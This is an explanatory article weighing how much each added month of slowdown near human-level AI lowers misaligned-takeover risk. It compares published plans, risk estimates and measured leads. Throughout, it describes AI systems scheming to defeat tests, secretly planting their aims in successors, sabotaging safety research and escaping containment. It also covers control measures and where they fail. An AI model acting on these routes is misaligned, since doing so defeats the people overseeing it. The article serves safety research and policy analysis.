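# What each additional month of slowdown near human-level AI buys for alignment work

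## Basic terms: lead time, slowdown and handoff

Several published plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) call for a slowdown when AI systems become about as good at AI research as the people who build them. A leading developer, a government or a group of states would hold back the building of more capable systems while researchers work to make the existing ones trustworthy. The proposed slowdowns last from a few months to about ten years. The plans depend on how much safer each added month makes the outcome, which nobody has measured.

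### Alignment, scheming and takeover

Most of the work done in the extra time would be alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including on tasks where nobody can check the result. Developers train a system by rewarding outputs that look right to them or to an automated checker, and the system can learn to earn the reward without acquiring the intended aim. A system whose aims differ from the intended ones is misaligned.

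Scheming is the form of misalignment that worries planners most. A scheming system hides its aims and deliberately behaves in ways that defeat the tests meant to reveal them. With most other faults, the developer can find the problem with a test, change the training and test again. This doesn't work for scheming, because an honest system and a scheming one would both behave well on the test. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, attributes a large fraction of the difficulty of trusting AI systems with major decisions to scheming.

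Takeover risk is the probability that misaligned AI systems end up in control against human wishes. It excludes cases where a human group seizes power with obedient AI or a terrorist gets help from AI. A takeover doesn't have to begin with an open revolt. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans). In the accompanying alignment roadmap, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen rank the possible routes to takeover. Their top-ranked route is a system secretly planting its own aims in the successors it helps build, followed by sabotage of safety research. Escape to computers outside the company ranks lower because most of the computing power a system would want is already inside.

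### Human-level AI and the handoff

Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods of using it. Finding better methods takes skilled researchers, who are scarce and slow to train. An AI system that could do their job would remove that limit. A developer could run many thousands of copies day and night, and the methods they found would produce a better AI researcher, which would find the next improvements sooner. Writers on the subject call the runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Redwood Research suggests that systems only as capable as top human experts might already run more than thirty times faster than people. Progress might not speed up by as much, because experiments need computing power, and if that runs short, the AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results. The strength of the loop is therefore in dispute,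 but in the strong case several years of research at the human pace would take months.

Safety work would then have to fit into the same months. For Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in his own name, the basic argument for restraint is that at each stage people need enough time to make sure the next generation of AI systems will not destroy humanity. He argues that this stays true when AI systems do most of the alignment work, even though they get more done in a month.

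Human-level AI here means AI that can do the work of AI researchers, including safety researchers, without being far beyond the best humans. The term describes the quality of the work, and the systems may be much faster and far more numerous than people. The roadmap uses a slightly different threshold, the lowest level of general ability at which people could sensibly put AI systems in charge if those systems were also aligned. This covers a wide range. Larsen's 80% interval for how much such systems would speed up AI research runs from 5 to 100 times, and he says he is pretty uncertain about it.

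Handoff is the point at which people pass the development and alignment of later AI systems, and the main decisions about it, to AI systems. The plans include it because human checking eventually becomes the slowest step, so a developer that insists on understanding every result falls behind one that does not. Past some level of ability, safeguards also could not hold a hostile system. Redwood Research does not require perfect alignment at handoff, but hopes for a starting state good enough that the first systems in charge make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves, with each generation doing the same for the next. The essay calls this state the "Basin of Good Deference" and says that nobody knows how easy it is to reach. If something like it exists, the slowdown only has to get one generation of AI systems over a threshold.

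The AI Futures Project's draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. They hand off decisions when the systems in practice choose what happens, even if a human still gives formal approval. For example, a programmer hands off a little trust when she ships AI-written code that could contain security holes she would never notice, and some decisions when she lets the AI choose how to organise the program. A full handoff of trust means that AI systems could take over the world if they tried, and a full handoff of decisions means that they steer society. The draft compares handing off decisions to having a child king with a trusted vizier, where the king's word is law but studying the vizier is the better way to predict the kingdom's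 next war.

One reader of the draft objected that the first notion is too broad, because a company's employees could ruin it if they all conspired, yet few people would say its shareholders have handed over trust. The draft treats both kinds as matters of degree. The objection matters for any plan that makes handoff an event with a date, because handoff may happen gradually without anyone deciding on it. Greenblatt and Larsen think companies will probably never hand off on purpose, and will simply build more capable systems until humans can no longer follow what is going on.

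### Lead time and slowdown

Lead time is how long the leading project could stop advancing before a less careful rival caught up. Suppose a developer called Alder reaches human-level AI on 1 January. Its nearest rival, Birch, spends little on safety and will reach the same level on 1 July, so Alder's lead is six months. Alder freezes the general abilities of its systems on 1 January and puts its people, its computers and the AI systems themselves to work on alignment. It hands off on 1 June, having used five months of its lead and kept one.

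Alder keeps the last month of its lead for after the handoff, when its AI systems must keep improving to stay ahead of Birch and must also align each new generation. If they started level with Birch, they would have no slack for alignment, but a month's lead lets them move a little more slowly. They may also gain more time themselves, for instance by making deals with rivals, lobbying for regulation, or sharing safety methods that Birch is willing to use. Redwood Research guesses that there is perhaps a more than 90% chance that AI systems with a good start could manage with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. It adds that nobody will know well, at the time of the decision, how large the reserve should be.

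Lead time depends on how fast the rival moves. If Birch begins to automate its own research, it may catch up on 1 April instead of 1 July, halving Alder's lead through no fault of Alder's. If someone steals Alder's most capable model and passes it to Birch, the lead may be gone in a day.

Carlsmith calls what Alder does "burning a lead". A single cautious developer can do this alone, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Carlsmith contrasts it with dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down knowing that others will pass it, perhaps while continuing to publish safety research for them to use. Governments can lengthen the time available by also restraining a developer's rivals, through domestic regulation or an agreement between states. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts plans into tiers, from A to E, by how much political will and lead time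 they assume.

A slowdown is a period in which general AI capabilities advance more slowly than they could. A pause is a slowdown in which they do not advance at all, as in Alder's case. The scenario in *AI 2040* is mostly a slowdown without a pause. The two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by forbidding rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, while development continues. A summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the result as progress at "a more historic pace". During its pause, Alder keeps its systems running, and its researchers may still improve them at narrow skills that safety work needs.

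### Four phases

The roadmap divides the course of events into four phases. Greenblatt and Larsen describe it as a very rough draft and offer it as advice rather than a forecast, written for a responsible company with a lead of months. In a comment on *AI 2040*, its own team stresses the difference from the main scenario, where people have many years with roughly human-level systems.

The first phase, preparation, has already begun. AI systems in this phase are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research. The phase ends when AI more than triples the pace of AI research and development labour, or when AI can do virtually everything a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025.

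In the next phase, mitigation, AI systems have become very useful, but scheming is a serious possibility and a scheming system could do real damage. Developers therefore depend on control, meaning safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access that should hold even if the system is hostile. They also work on elicitation, which means getting a system to do the best safety work it can. General capabilities keep rising throughout. In the invented case, this phase lasts until 1 January.

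In the plans, the pause begins by default when the systems are capable enough to take over the work but can't yet be trusted with it, and it ends at the handoff. Between 1 January and 1 June, Alder uses most of its lead to find out whether its systems scheme, correct them, and make them reliable at work that humans find hard to check.

In the fourth phase, after handoff, the people at the leading project no longer need an overall strategy, because the AI systems now handle it. Competitors are still a danger, and the roadmap sketches several ways that danger might end. If alignment turns out to take few extra resources, the leader can give its methods away and rivals will adopt them. Otherwise, the leader's systems must stay ahead until rivals can no longer catch up, persuade governments to restrict the competitors, or stop those competitors by sabotage.

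### The value of one more month

R(T) is the takeover risk when the slowdown lasts T months. The value of the next month is R(T) − R(T + 1), the amount by which the risk falls if the slowdown lasts one month longer and everything else stays the same. If Alder's takeover risk were 30% after a five-month slowdown and 28% after a six-month one (both figures are invented), the sixth month would be worth two percentage points. The seventh month could be worth a different amount.

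"Everything else" includes the reserve. The comparison is between an Alder with a six-month lead that pauses for five months and an Alder with a seven-month lead that pauses for six, so each keeps one month in reserve. If Alder instead pauses for all six months of a six-month lead, it gains a month of alignment work but gives up its margin over Birch. The roadmap treats the actual length of the pause as this second kind of trade, between the gain from further work and the chance of being overtaken. Weighing these requires some idea of the gain. The comparison also holds fixed the level of AI at which the slowdown starts and the people and computers assigned to safety. Any danger that grows with waiting is counted separately, as a drawback.

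An extra month can lower the risk through safety progress or through risk evaluation. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* defines safety progress as the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and risk evaluation as the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step is. Its third factor, capability restraint, supplies the time that the other two use. Suppose Alder spends its sixth month on tests and discovers that its systems scheme. Every observer's estimate of the danger goes up, but the actual risk has probably gone down, because Alder now has a reason not to hand off on 1 June. A falling estimate is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that the time was well spent. No one can run the arrival of human-level AI twice, once with a longer slowdown, so every figure for R is a judgement or comes from a model that rests on judgements.

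Whether a slowdown is possible at all is a separate question of politics and incentives. In Carlsmith's simple model of two countries, each expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each then has reason to rush if the other rushes but may well prefer to wait if the other waits, which makes agreement easier than in a plain arms race. But the 10% depends on an assumption about how much the extra time reduces the risk. If that figure were 45%, rushing would add only five percentage points of risk instead of forty, and much of the reason to wait would disappear.

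The arrival date of human-level AI is also a separate question. A later arrival leaves more years to prepare, so the risk may start lower, but we can't infer from a forecast of the year how much a month of slowdown would help once the systems exist.

Delay can also be good or bad for reasons unrelated to takeover. It postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence for people now alive. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in few hands, and that unwise restraint would give authoritarian states an advantage. He guesses that counting other risks, such as bioweapons and mass unemployment, usually strengthens the case for going slowly. A month of delay could reduce takeover risk and still do more harm than good, or it could be worthwhile for protecting jobs even if it left that risk unchanged. Carlsmith wants governments and companies to be able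 to slow down when safety requires it, but he accepts that every available way of doing so could do more harm than good even while substantial misalignment risk remains.

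## How much time each tier of plan assumes, and the risk its authors expect

The published plans assume between zero and about ten years of extra time. Greenblatt links each amount to the actors who would have to provide it.

| Tier | Who supplies the time | Time for safety work | What happens in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | States, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI capabilities rise slowly under control |
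| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside the company has little backing | Little or none | The team gets what safety research it can from the AI systems, with limited computing power, and prepares a plausibly safe handoff |
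| E | Nobody | Little or none | Almost no dedicated effort, so the remaining task is to raise political will |

Greenblatt personally estimates takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Spread over ten years, the 68-point difference averages 0.57 percentage points per added month. At that rate, a company that spent a six-month lead on alignment would only reduce its risk from 75% to about 72%. Greenblatt's advice to work mainly on Plans C and D suggests that a company's few months would reduce risk by more than this average, though he also weighs how likely each tier is to come about.

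### The tiers in between

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, also estimated the risk for the middle tiers. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces his figures, which are medians over the different ways each plan might go if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

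Lifland's plan letters match Greenblatt's only roughly. His Plan D is a race at close to full speed in which at least 1% of resources go to safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead, with no domestic regulation. Plan C+ adds domestic regulation and measures such as export controls. Plan B gains time by sabotaging China's AI projects, either with physical force or through cyberattacks and supply chain pressure.

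Greenblatt counts the lead available for safety work, whereas Lifland counts the length of the takeoff, from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. Even an unrestrained race takes about a year by Lifland's measure.

The table below gives each plan's risk of a misaligned takeover, which is 100 minus his chance of avoiding one, and the fall in risk per month added since the row above. Plan B's 30 months is the midpoint between about two years for the cyber version and about three for the physical one.

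| Plan | Length of takeoff | Takeover risk | Months added | Fall in risk (points) | Points per added month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 months | 75% | | | |
| C | 13.2 months | 60% | 1.2 | 15 | 12.5 |
| C+ | 18 months | 55% | 4.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| B | 30 months | 50% | 12 | 5 | 0.4 |
| A | 72 months | 28% | 42 | 22 | 0.5 |

The risk falls by 47 points over 60 months from Plan D to Plan A, an average of about 0.8 points a month. This is close to the average from Greenblatt's two figures, but the monthly drop ranges from 0.4 to 12.5 points.

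A month of slowdown cannot be worth 12.5 percentage points, because at that rate six months would remove the entire 75% risk. The figure is so large because the calculation divides by 1.2 months, the difference between "about 1 year" and "about 1.1 years". Rounding alone could make the true gap anything from a few days to more than two months.

Greenblatt's lead times give quite different results from the same risks. If Plan D has no lead, Plan C has 5.5 months, Plan B has 24 and Plan A has 120, the steps become:

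- D to C: 15 ÷ 5.5 = 2.7 points a month
- C to B: 10 ÷ 18.5 = 0.5 points a month
- B to A: 22 ÷ 96 = 0.2 points a month

This mixes one person's risks with another's lead times, so it only checks how much the choice of lead times matters. It matters a lot, because switching cuts the apparent value of the first months by more than three quarters and that of the years Plan A adds by more than half. With Lifland's lead times, a month of Plan A is worth slightly more than a month of Plan B, but with Greenblatt's it is worth less than half as much. So comparing the tiers can't show whether the benefit of extra time shrinks as a slowdown lengthens.

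Lifland and Greenblatt also disagree about the risk under Plan A, although both worked on *AI 2040*. Lifland's estimate is 28%, four times Greenblatt's 7%. The 21-point gap is almost as large as the improvement Lifland expects from moving from Plan B to Plan A. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Greenblatt allows ten years and Lifland's typical attempt lasts about six. It may also matter that a median over many possible versions of a plan will include clumsy ones.

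### What else changes from one tier to the next

Even exact estimates would not show how much each month of slowdown reduces risk, because the tiers differ in much more than time. The step from Plan D to Plan C shows this best. In the scenario's Plan C branch, American companies tell the president that they can "spend 20% of our compute on safety research" and still outpace China. A developer that went from 1% to 20% would give safety researchers twenty times the computing power, even if it never slowed down. It would also have leaders who act on what those researchers find. Most of the 15 points that Lifland credits to Plan C probably come from leaders' willingness to act, because his Plan C lengthens the takeoff by only about five weeks.

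Plan B also changes several things at once. The government merges the staff, computing power and algorithms of the major American laboratories into one project, which ends the race between them. The plan has a year more than Plan C+, but Lifland estimates an improvement of only five points, and he gives both plans a 25% chance of what he calls a great future. Gaining time through sabotage also risks war. In the scenario, the rivalry with China escalates from cyberattacks to physical attacks until the president must choose between handing off to the AI systems and moving closer to war.

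In Plan A the extra years come with rules that would lower the risk even in a short slowdown. Almost all AI research is open to inspection, so rival laboratories and outside auditors can see how each advanced model was trained and might notice if someone has given it hidden aims. AI systems from different developers monitor each other. The agreement also restrains the competitor that would otherwise force an early handoff. Lifland's estimated 22-point difference in risk between Plans B and A covers this whole package, and his figures don't show how much of that difference would remain if the slowdown lasted one year instead of six.

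Tiers C and C+ come closest to a fair comparison, since the same country slows down for the same reason and regulation adds a few more months. Comparing them gives about one point less risk per month. This estimate is also weak, because both risks look rounded to the nearest five points. The difference Lifland has in mind could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost ten points. Regulation would also slow the leader's domestic rivals and leave it with more of its lead at the handoff, a benefit separate from the extra months.

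A cleaner test would hold the plan fixed and change only its length. Plan S, another option in *AI 2040*, halts the advance of the most capable systems for at least a few years. An estimate of its risk might have come close to such a test, but Lifland's table doesn't include one. Greenblatt's tiers don't allow this comparison either. His Plan C covers leads of two to nine months, so it doesn't separate a five-month pause from a six-month one, which is the difference a company would care about most.

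### The ten years of AI 2040

*AI 2040* gives the most detailed account of what a ten-year plan would do with its time. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says the development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The delay runs from 2030 to 2040, and the start date is a judgement. Hamamoto explains that when the project started, Larsen gave about even odds that AI research would be fully automated by 2030, and that Kokotajlo expects things to move somewhat faster.

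The slowdown begins in 2029, when the United States and China agree to pause all new training runs. Companies can keep running their existing models. This first pause is mostly meant to make the agreement verifiable. Inspectors spend the year locating the world's AI chips, and each country installs devices in the other's datacentres that would reveal new training.

In *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, research restarts in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities that the two countries raise together, at the same rate. They favour larger training runs over better algorithms as the source of progress, because a datacentre can be switched off but a leaked algorithm can't be taken back. The economy still grows by about 50% in 2032.

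In this scenario, AI systems match the best human experts in every field in 2035, and the two governments pause capability increases for a second time, for five years. People do not yet trust the systems, so they confine them to guarded datacentres and have AI systems from other companies and countries check everything they do. Under these conditions the systems work on alignment, which the scenario describes as a science by 2038. People begin to trust the systems in 2039, and regulators start loosening the limits in 2040. Institutions pass to AI control until humans could no longer shut the systems down, and careful development towards superintelligence resumes.

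The decade therefore contains two pauses with five years of restrained growth between them. People have AI systems at the level of top experts for only the second half of the decade. Astral Codex Ten gives this last stage about ten years, but its dates for the pause (the mid-2030s) and the handover (around 2040) are only about five years apart.

The ten years also cover only the time up to the handoff. The scenario's AI systems move on to superintelligence soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says this is mainly for the sake of the story. It says that if the trusted systems judged they needed until 2100 to be sure of their successors, people should give them that time. The post limits only the period before the handoff to a decade or two, citing the risk that the agreement would collapse or a hidden project would catch up.

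Lifland's median for Plan A is about six years from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover, compared with roughly ten years in the *AI 2040* scenario. The scenario's schedule therefore seems to describe an attempt that goes better than Lifland would typically expect. His 28% risk estimate applies to the six-year timeline.

### Leads measured so far

*AI 2040* lays out a ten-year plan, Plan A, that its authors do not think is likely. Hamamoto reports that five of them put its likelihood at 3 to 15%, compared with 10 to 20% for Plan C and 25 to 50% for Plan D, the race. The low odds of Plan A make the size of the front-runner's own lead important.

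Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap for Plan C assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months, a slightly wider range than Greenblatt gave earlier. Although they wrote it for a responsible company, they say a misaligned takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, which agrees with Lifland's 60% estimate.

Recent AI models give some idea of how long such leads last. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, and no later model has come close to that. OpenAI's o1 held it for just over three months. First place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

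Seven weeks is below the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. After the one-month reserve that Redwood Research suggests, a company would have about three weeks left for alignment. But a model's stay at the top is a poor measure of its developer's lead. A company can displace its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 followed o1-mini. The index also understates a company's lead if the company has stronger unreleased systems, and overstates it if a rival is holding back a better model. Finally, the index measures general ability, so a developer could be ahead on it while trailing in automating AI research, which matters more for these plans.

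The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Whether Plan C has enough time therefore depends on who the leader's closest rivals are. The leader may have only weeks if other American companies keep racing. If they slow down too, voluntarily or by law, its closest rivals are Chinese and its average lead is seven months, well inside Greenblatt's range. This is roughly the move from Plan C to C+ in Lifland's estimates, although he estimates that the move adds only about five months to takeoff.

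Plan B needs one to three years, but the average measured gap is under a year. Only the largest, at 14 months, would reach the lower end of that range. A government that wanted two years would have to gain most of that time by holding China back.

Models that anyone can download make the calculation harder, because a less careful group could build on them without matching the leaders' research. Epoch AI estimates that these open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points on the index. The four-month lag means that the best closed models were at the open models' present level about four months ago, but lead time depends on how long the followers would need to gain those 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the followers would need 8 ÷ 14 ×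 12, or about seven months.

Followers might need longer to catch up, because a leader that stops releasing better models also stops showing them what works. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen consider an extreme version, in which China advances mostly by using models and algorithms leaked from American companies. America would then lose almost none of its lead by slowing down early, since China would slow down too. But an index of released models would give little warning if the followers, like Birch, began to automate their own research.

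## Why the plans slow down at human level and not earlier or later

A developer with a lead of a few months can choose when to use it. Alder could have stopped last summer, when its systems were weaker, or it could stop later, when they are smarter than its own researchers. Greenblatt and Larsen advise it to stop at the roadmap's handoff threshold, Min-H (minimum handoff). Systems at that level could take over AI research, including safety work, if they were aligned and developers had fixed their narrow weaknesses. The threshold doesn't require alignment, so a scheming system can meet it.

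The roadmap doesn't argue fully for this stopping point, but four claims together make the case:

1. Later months are more productive, because AI systems do much of the work.
2. By then, the systems available for study resemble the ones that could take over.
3. Takeover is less likely on the way to Min-H than beyond it.
4. People cannot check the work of much stronger systems fast enough to gain from having them.

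The claims about productivity and resemblance are reasons not to slow down before human level, and those about risk and checking are reasons not to wait until after it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has another reason to wait. It warns against slowing AI lightly, because that would delay faster growth and new cures. It would slow AI only once automated AI research crossed thresholds that analysts had tied to severe risks. That is close to Min-H, but the motive is to avoid delaying these benefits before a slowdown is needed.

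### Later months get more done

Suppose AI systems double the pace of safety research from July and quadruple it once Alder reaches human level, which without a pause happens on 1 January (both figures are invented). If Alder pauses at human level and hands off on 1 June, it gets six months at double pace and five at quadruple pace, which equals 32 months of unaided research. If it instead pauses from July to the end of November, it reaches human level on 1 June and has to hand off that day, after eleven months at double pace, or 22 months of unaided research. Pausing at human level therefore gains ten months of research, which is the five months of pause times the difference between the two speeds.

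AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies the same reasoning to regulation. One of its proposals would give companies an incentive to advance whenever they have a strong safety case, so that there is more time to use capable systems for safety research. The project admits that judgements of risk are subjective, which makes the scheme vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

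Waiting until human level to slow down gains nothing for work that AI help doesn't speed up, such as a long experiment or the months outside experts need to come to trust a result. For that work, a month before human level gets as much done as a month at human level, and starting early is better because later work can build on it. The gain would also be small if human-level AI systems were excellent programmers but poor at the conceptual side of alignment.

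AI labour also speeds up capability research, possibly by more than it speeds up safety research, so waiting could leave safety further behind. This matters less during a pause, when Alder has set capability research aside and its AI systems work only on safety. But it matters a great deal in the months before, and the calculation above assumes that Alder really does stop on 1 January. Saving a month for later does no good if Alder's managers then decide to keep going, as Greenblatt and Larsen expect most companies to do, whereas stopping early at least guarantees that the company stops.

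### The systems come to resemble the dangerous ones

To scheme, a system has to recognise tests and have aims that make deceiving the testers worthwhile. Weak systems may lack both, so a developer that pauses early might spend the time testing remedies for scheming on systems that don't scheme.

As substitutes for real schemers, researchers can train a model to behave as they imagine a schemer would, or study a different behaviour with a similar structure, such as a model that voices conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Greenblatt warns that results from the trained imitations might not carry over to real schemers at all. The roadmap includes a low-confidence guess that half the expected value of this research comes from models that scheme more or less naturally, some of them after training designed to encourage it. A third comes from the structural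 analogies and a sixth from the imitations. If the guess is roughly right, much of the useful work can't begin until models are able to scheme without being taught.

A natural schemer has an incentive to avoid being caught and studied, and a more capable one will be better at avoiding it. This makes the models researchers would learn the most from the hardest to identify.

This claim also supports waiting only until scheming appears, which the roadmap describes as plausible from the start of its mitigation phase, before Min-H. If resemblance were the only consideration, Alder could stop well before human level.

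### The risk is lower before the threshold

Greenblatt and Larsen's advice depends on an assumption they don't state, that the months before Min-H are less dangerous than the months after. If both were equally dangerous, a developer would have no safe period in which to save its lead.

The plans rely on keeping untrusted systems contained while they work. Greenblatt and Larsen call the highest level of ability at which this is possible "Max-C". Above it, either the systems can defeat the safeguards or the burden of the safeguards outweighs the value of the work. They expect Max-C to be above Min-H, which would let a developer get human-level work from systems it doesn't trust, but they flag this as uncertain. If Max-C were below Min-H, Alder would have to go through a period when its systems were dangerous but not yet good enough to take over the safety work. They think a company with a short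 lead should probably do so anyway, because the extra time at Min-H lowers the total risk by more than this period adds. They also discuss dropping containment before Min-H and hoping the systems aren't scheming, which saves effort for later work, but they treat this as a gamble for a company that is otherwise short of time.

It is also hard to assign a takeover to a period. A system could plant its own aims in a successor before Min-H, and nobody might notice until years after the handoff. Dating takeovers by when they became visible would then make the period before Min-H look safe. A fair comparison would date each takeover to the month it became unavoidable, and nobody has attempted that.

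### People cannot check much stronger systems

Greenblatt and Larsen argue against continuing past human level before slowing down, because human understanding would then limit the pace of research. Alder can't yet trust the systems, so its people must follow the research well enough to know that it is right. Stronger systems would produce results faster than people could absorb them, and Alder would have to hold them back until its people caught up. It would take on the danger of a stronger system and get little extra research for it.

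This argument is most convincing for research that is hard to check. When a result is easy to check, such as whether a program passes a thorough test, people can use the work of a system much smarter than they are. Some safety work is easy to check, including part of the work on verifying international agreements, and a stronger system might be worth having for those tasks.

The claim that AI labour makes later months more productive is also in tension with the claim about checking. The first assumes that the amount and quality of labour limit progress, while the second assumes that human understanding does. Both can hold at different levels of ability, and the best place to stop is roughly where human understanding becomes the main limit. That point may not be at Min-H. Alder should stop sooner if human checking already limits the research a year before human level, because the last months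 of scaling would then mostly add risk, and should go further if checking becomes the limit only well past human level. Greenblatt and Larsen describe their view on this as something they "currently think".

### When the advice changes

Greenblatt and Larsen list several situations in which a developer should not simply stop at Min-H. One is when the developer has a large lead, because a project with years to spare can pause earlier and still have plenty of time left at human level. They think a single company is unlikely to be in this position, but the two governments in the *AI 2040* scenario are.

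Another case is poor security, where China depends on leaked American work, so American companies lose almost none of their lead by slowing down early. They could then move at whatever pace China would reach by itself, which the roadmap calls "China match". They might never fully pause, or they might match China's pace until Min-H and use their remaining lead there. This requires the American companies to coordinate, since otherwise they would still race each other. It also becomes less useful as security improves, because a company that protects its models well loses more of its lead by slowing down early. The arrangement could also end if China's own researchers sped up.

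In other situations, a developer should go beyond Min-H before handing off. One is when developers can contain stronger systems and the research is limited by the systems' abilities rather than by human checking. Another is when a developer is confident that its method will prevent scheming up to some higher level, but hasn't finished the other work that a handoff requires. The authors doubt that this will come up, because they expect scheming to be the main obstacle. A developer might also need a particular ability for some other purpose, such as sabotaging a rival project or helping to raise human intelligence.

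The last case is desperation. A safety team under Plan D can't stop its company from scaling, and may have to wait for more capable systems before it can do even basic work on a handoff. Very good safety methods and a desperate situation are therefore both reasons to go further before handing off.

### Whether an AI that can solve alignment is safe to use

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, think these plans stop too late. In *The Problem*, MIRI advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI. It expects weak systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong systems to fall well outside the human range. If so, Alder may never have a large staff of AI researchers of roughly human ability.

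If AI systems lag at conceptual research that is hard to check, they will reach the Min-H threshold only when that skill catches up, and by then they may be far beyond people at everything else in AI research. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that the speed-up at Min-H could be huge in this case. "Human-level" would describe the systems' weakest relevant skill, and they might be much better than humans at hacking and at predicting the people watching them.

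The deeper objection is that aligning a system smarter than any person seems to require original thought about minds that nobody understands yet. An AI system capable of that thought could probably also understand its overseers and work out what they would miss. So critics tend to think that any system able to do the hard parts of alignment research will already be too dangerous and untrustworthy to use. They aren't reassured that weak AI systems can help supervise other weak systems, because they expected that to work and see it as little evidence about supervising a superhuman one.

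*Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* makes a related complaint about a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the US government builds a long lead and uses it to solve alignment. The response compares this to hoping that an excellent bureaucracy will solve "a thirty-digit combination lock" within a handful of years, inventing several new fields on the way. If the comparison is apt, extra time brings no visible progress until the whole problem is solved, because a lock with 29 correct digits is still shut and nobody trying it learns which digit is wrong. Faster workers help much less with such a problem than with one where each partial success shows the way to the next.

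Defenders of the plans think alignment gives more feedback than a lock does. With human-level systems, researchers could see under what conditions dangerous misalignment appears and change the training until it stops. Those systems would also be risky, but people could probably contain them, unlike a superintelligence. In a LessWrong discussion of these options, one advocate of continuing under control thought it plausible that contained AI systems could do work that matters for survival. The advocate thought moderately superhuman systems might also be containable, at least in certain domains, but was not confident and did not claim that containment would be enough. If containment failed, Plan A would fall back on raising human intelligence.

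The roadmap also includes a proposal to split the problem in two. Developers would first use contained systems to learn how to avoid scheming, and only then give open-ended work to systems that don't scheme. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest this for projects to enhance human intelligence, but it would apply to alignment too. It works best if avoiding scheming is much easier than making a system fit to take charge. A MIRI researcher could reply that avoiding scheming is the hard part, and the roadmap partly supports this, since it puts most of the difficulty of a good handoff there. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on whether people can make and verify progress against scheming with the help of systems that may be scheming. If they can, human level is a sensible place to stop. Otherwise, a pause there produces research that nobody can rely on, and extending it won't help much.

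Replying to a reader, a member of the *AI 2040* team conceded part of the critics' case, agreeing that making AI systems good enough at philosophy "may be very difficult and not happen by default" and wishing the team had thought about it more carefully. Plan A addresses this by allowing many years with such systems, which a company using up a five-month lead doesn't have.

Carlsmith would have the safety community keep working on both technical research and restraint. He disagrees with campaigners who want it to more or less give up the research in favor of restraint. He thinks learning to make automated alignment researchers safe is extremely worthwhile, even if alignment turns out to be hard.

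### Whether an early halt would last

Critics who want an earlier stop usually want governments to impose it on everyone. Alder's lead is fixed, so a month of it used in July isn't available in January. But if a treaty halts everyone for a year now, that need not shorten a later halt, unless the treaty has a limited term.

*Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, compares two options that both begin with moving the world's AI chips to places that inspectors can watch. Governments would then either forbid frontier development (a shutdown) or let it continue slowly, with contained AI systems doing much of the alignment research (a controlled takeoff). Raemon prefers a shutdown but thinks a controlled takeoff would be much better than the present course, and allows that AI might help to align AI. Raemon's main worry is that a company whose competitor is about to ship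 the next model has a strong incentive to conclude that its current safeguards are good enough. Raemon is fairly confident that alignment needs some precise conceptual reasoning and that companies under this pressure are badly placed to find out how much. Either option would remove the pressure if a trusted third party decided when the next training run could start.

One commenter on the post replied that an early halt might achieve very little. It could come before AI systems were any use for alignment research, and it might ban a lot of safety research too. It could then end if elections or deaths replaced the leaders who agreed to it, the balance of power shifted, or hidden datacentres became easier to build. Development would run quickly through the remaining levels of capability, and people would face much the same risk some years later. Carlsmith similarly worries, about restraint in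 general, that progress builds up during it and then reaches a society that hasn't adapted.

Raemon argues that anyone able to impose a long halt could also insist on a slow takeoff afterwards. That is true only if the same authority still exists when the halt ends. The Plan A advocate quoted earlier replied that such agreements often broke down in the team's war games.

Another reason MIRI wants to act early is that it expects limits on AI development to become harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while people keep today's useful applications. The team believes this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but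 expects advances in AI to make it less effective. For instance, better algorithms would let a secret project do more with fewer chips. Waiting for human-level AI would therefore mean signing a weaker agreement, a disadvantage that neither Alder's calculation nor the four claims includes.

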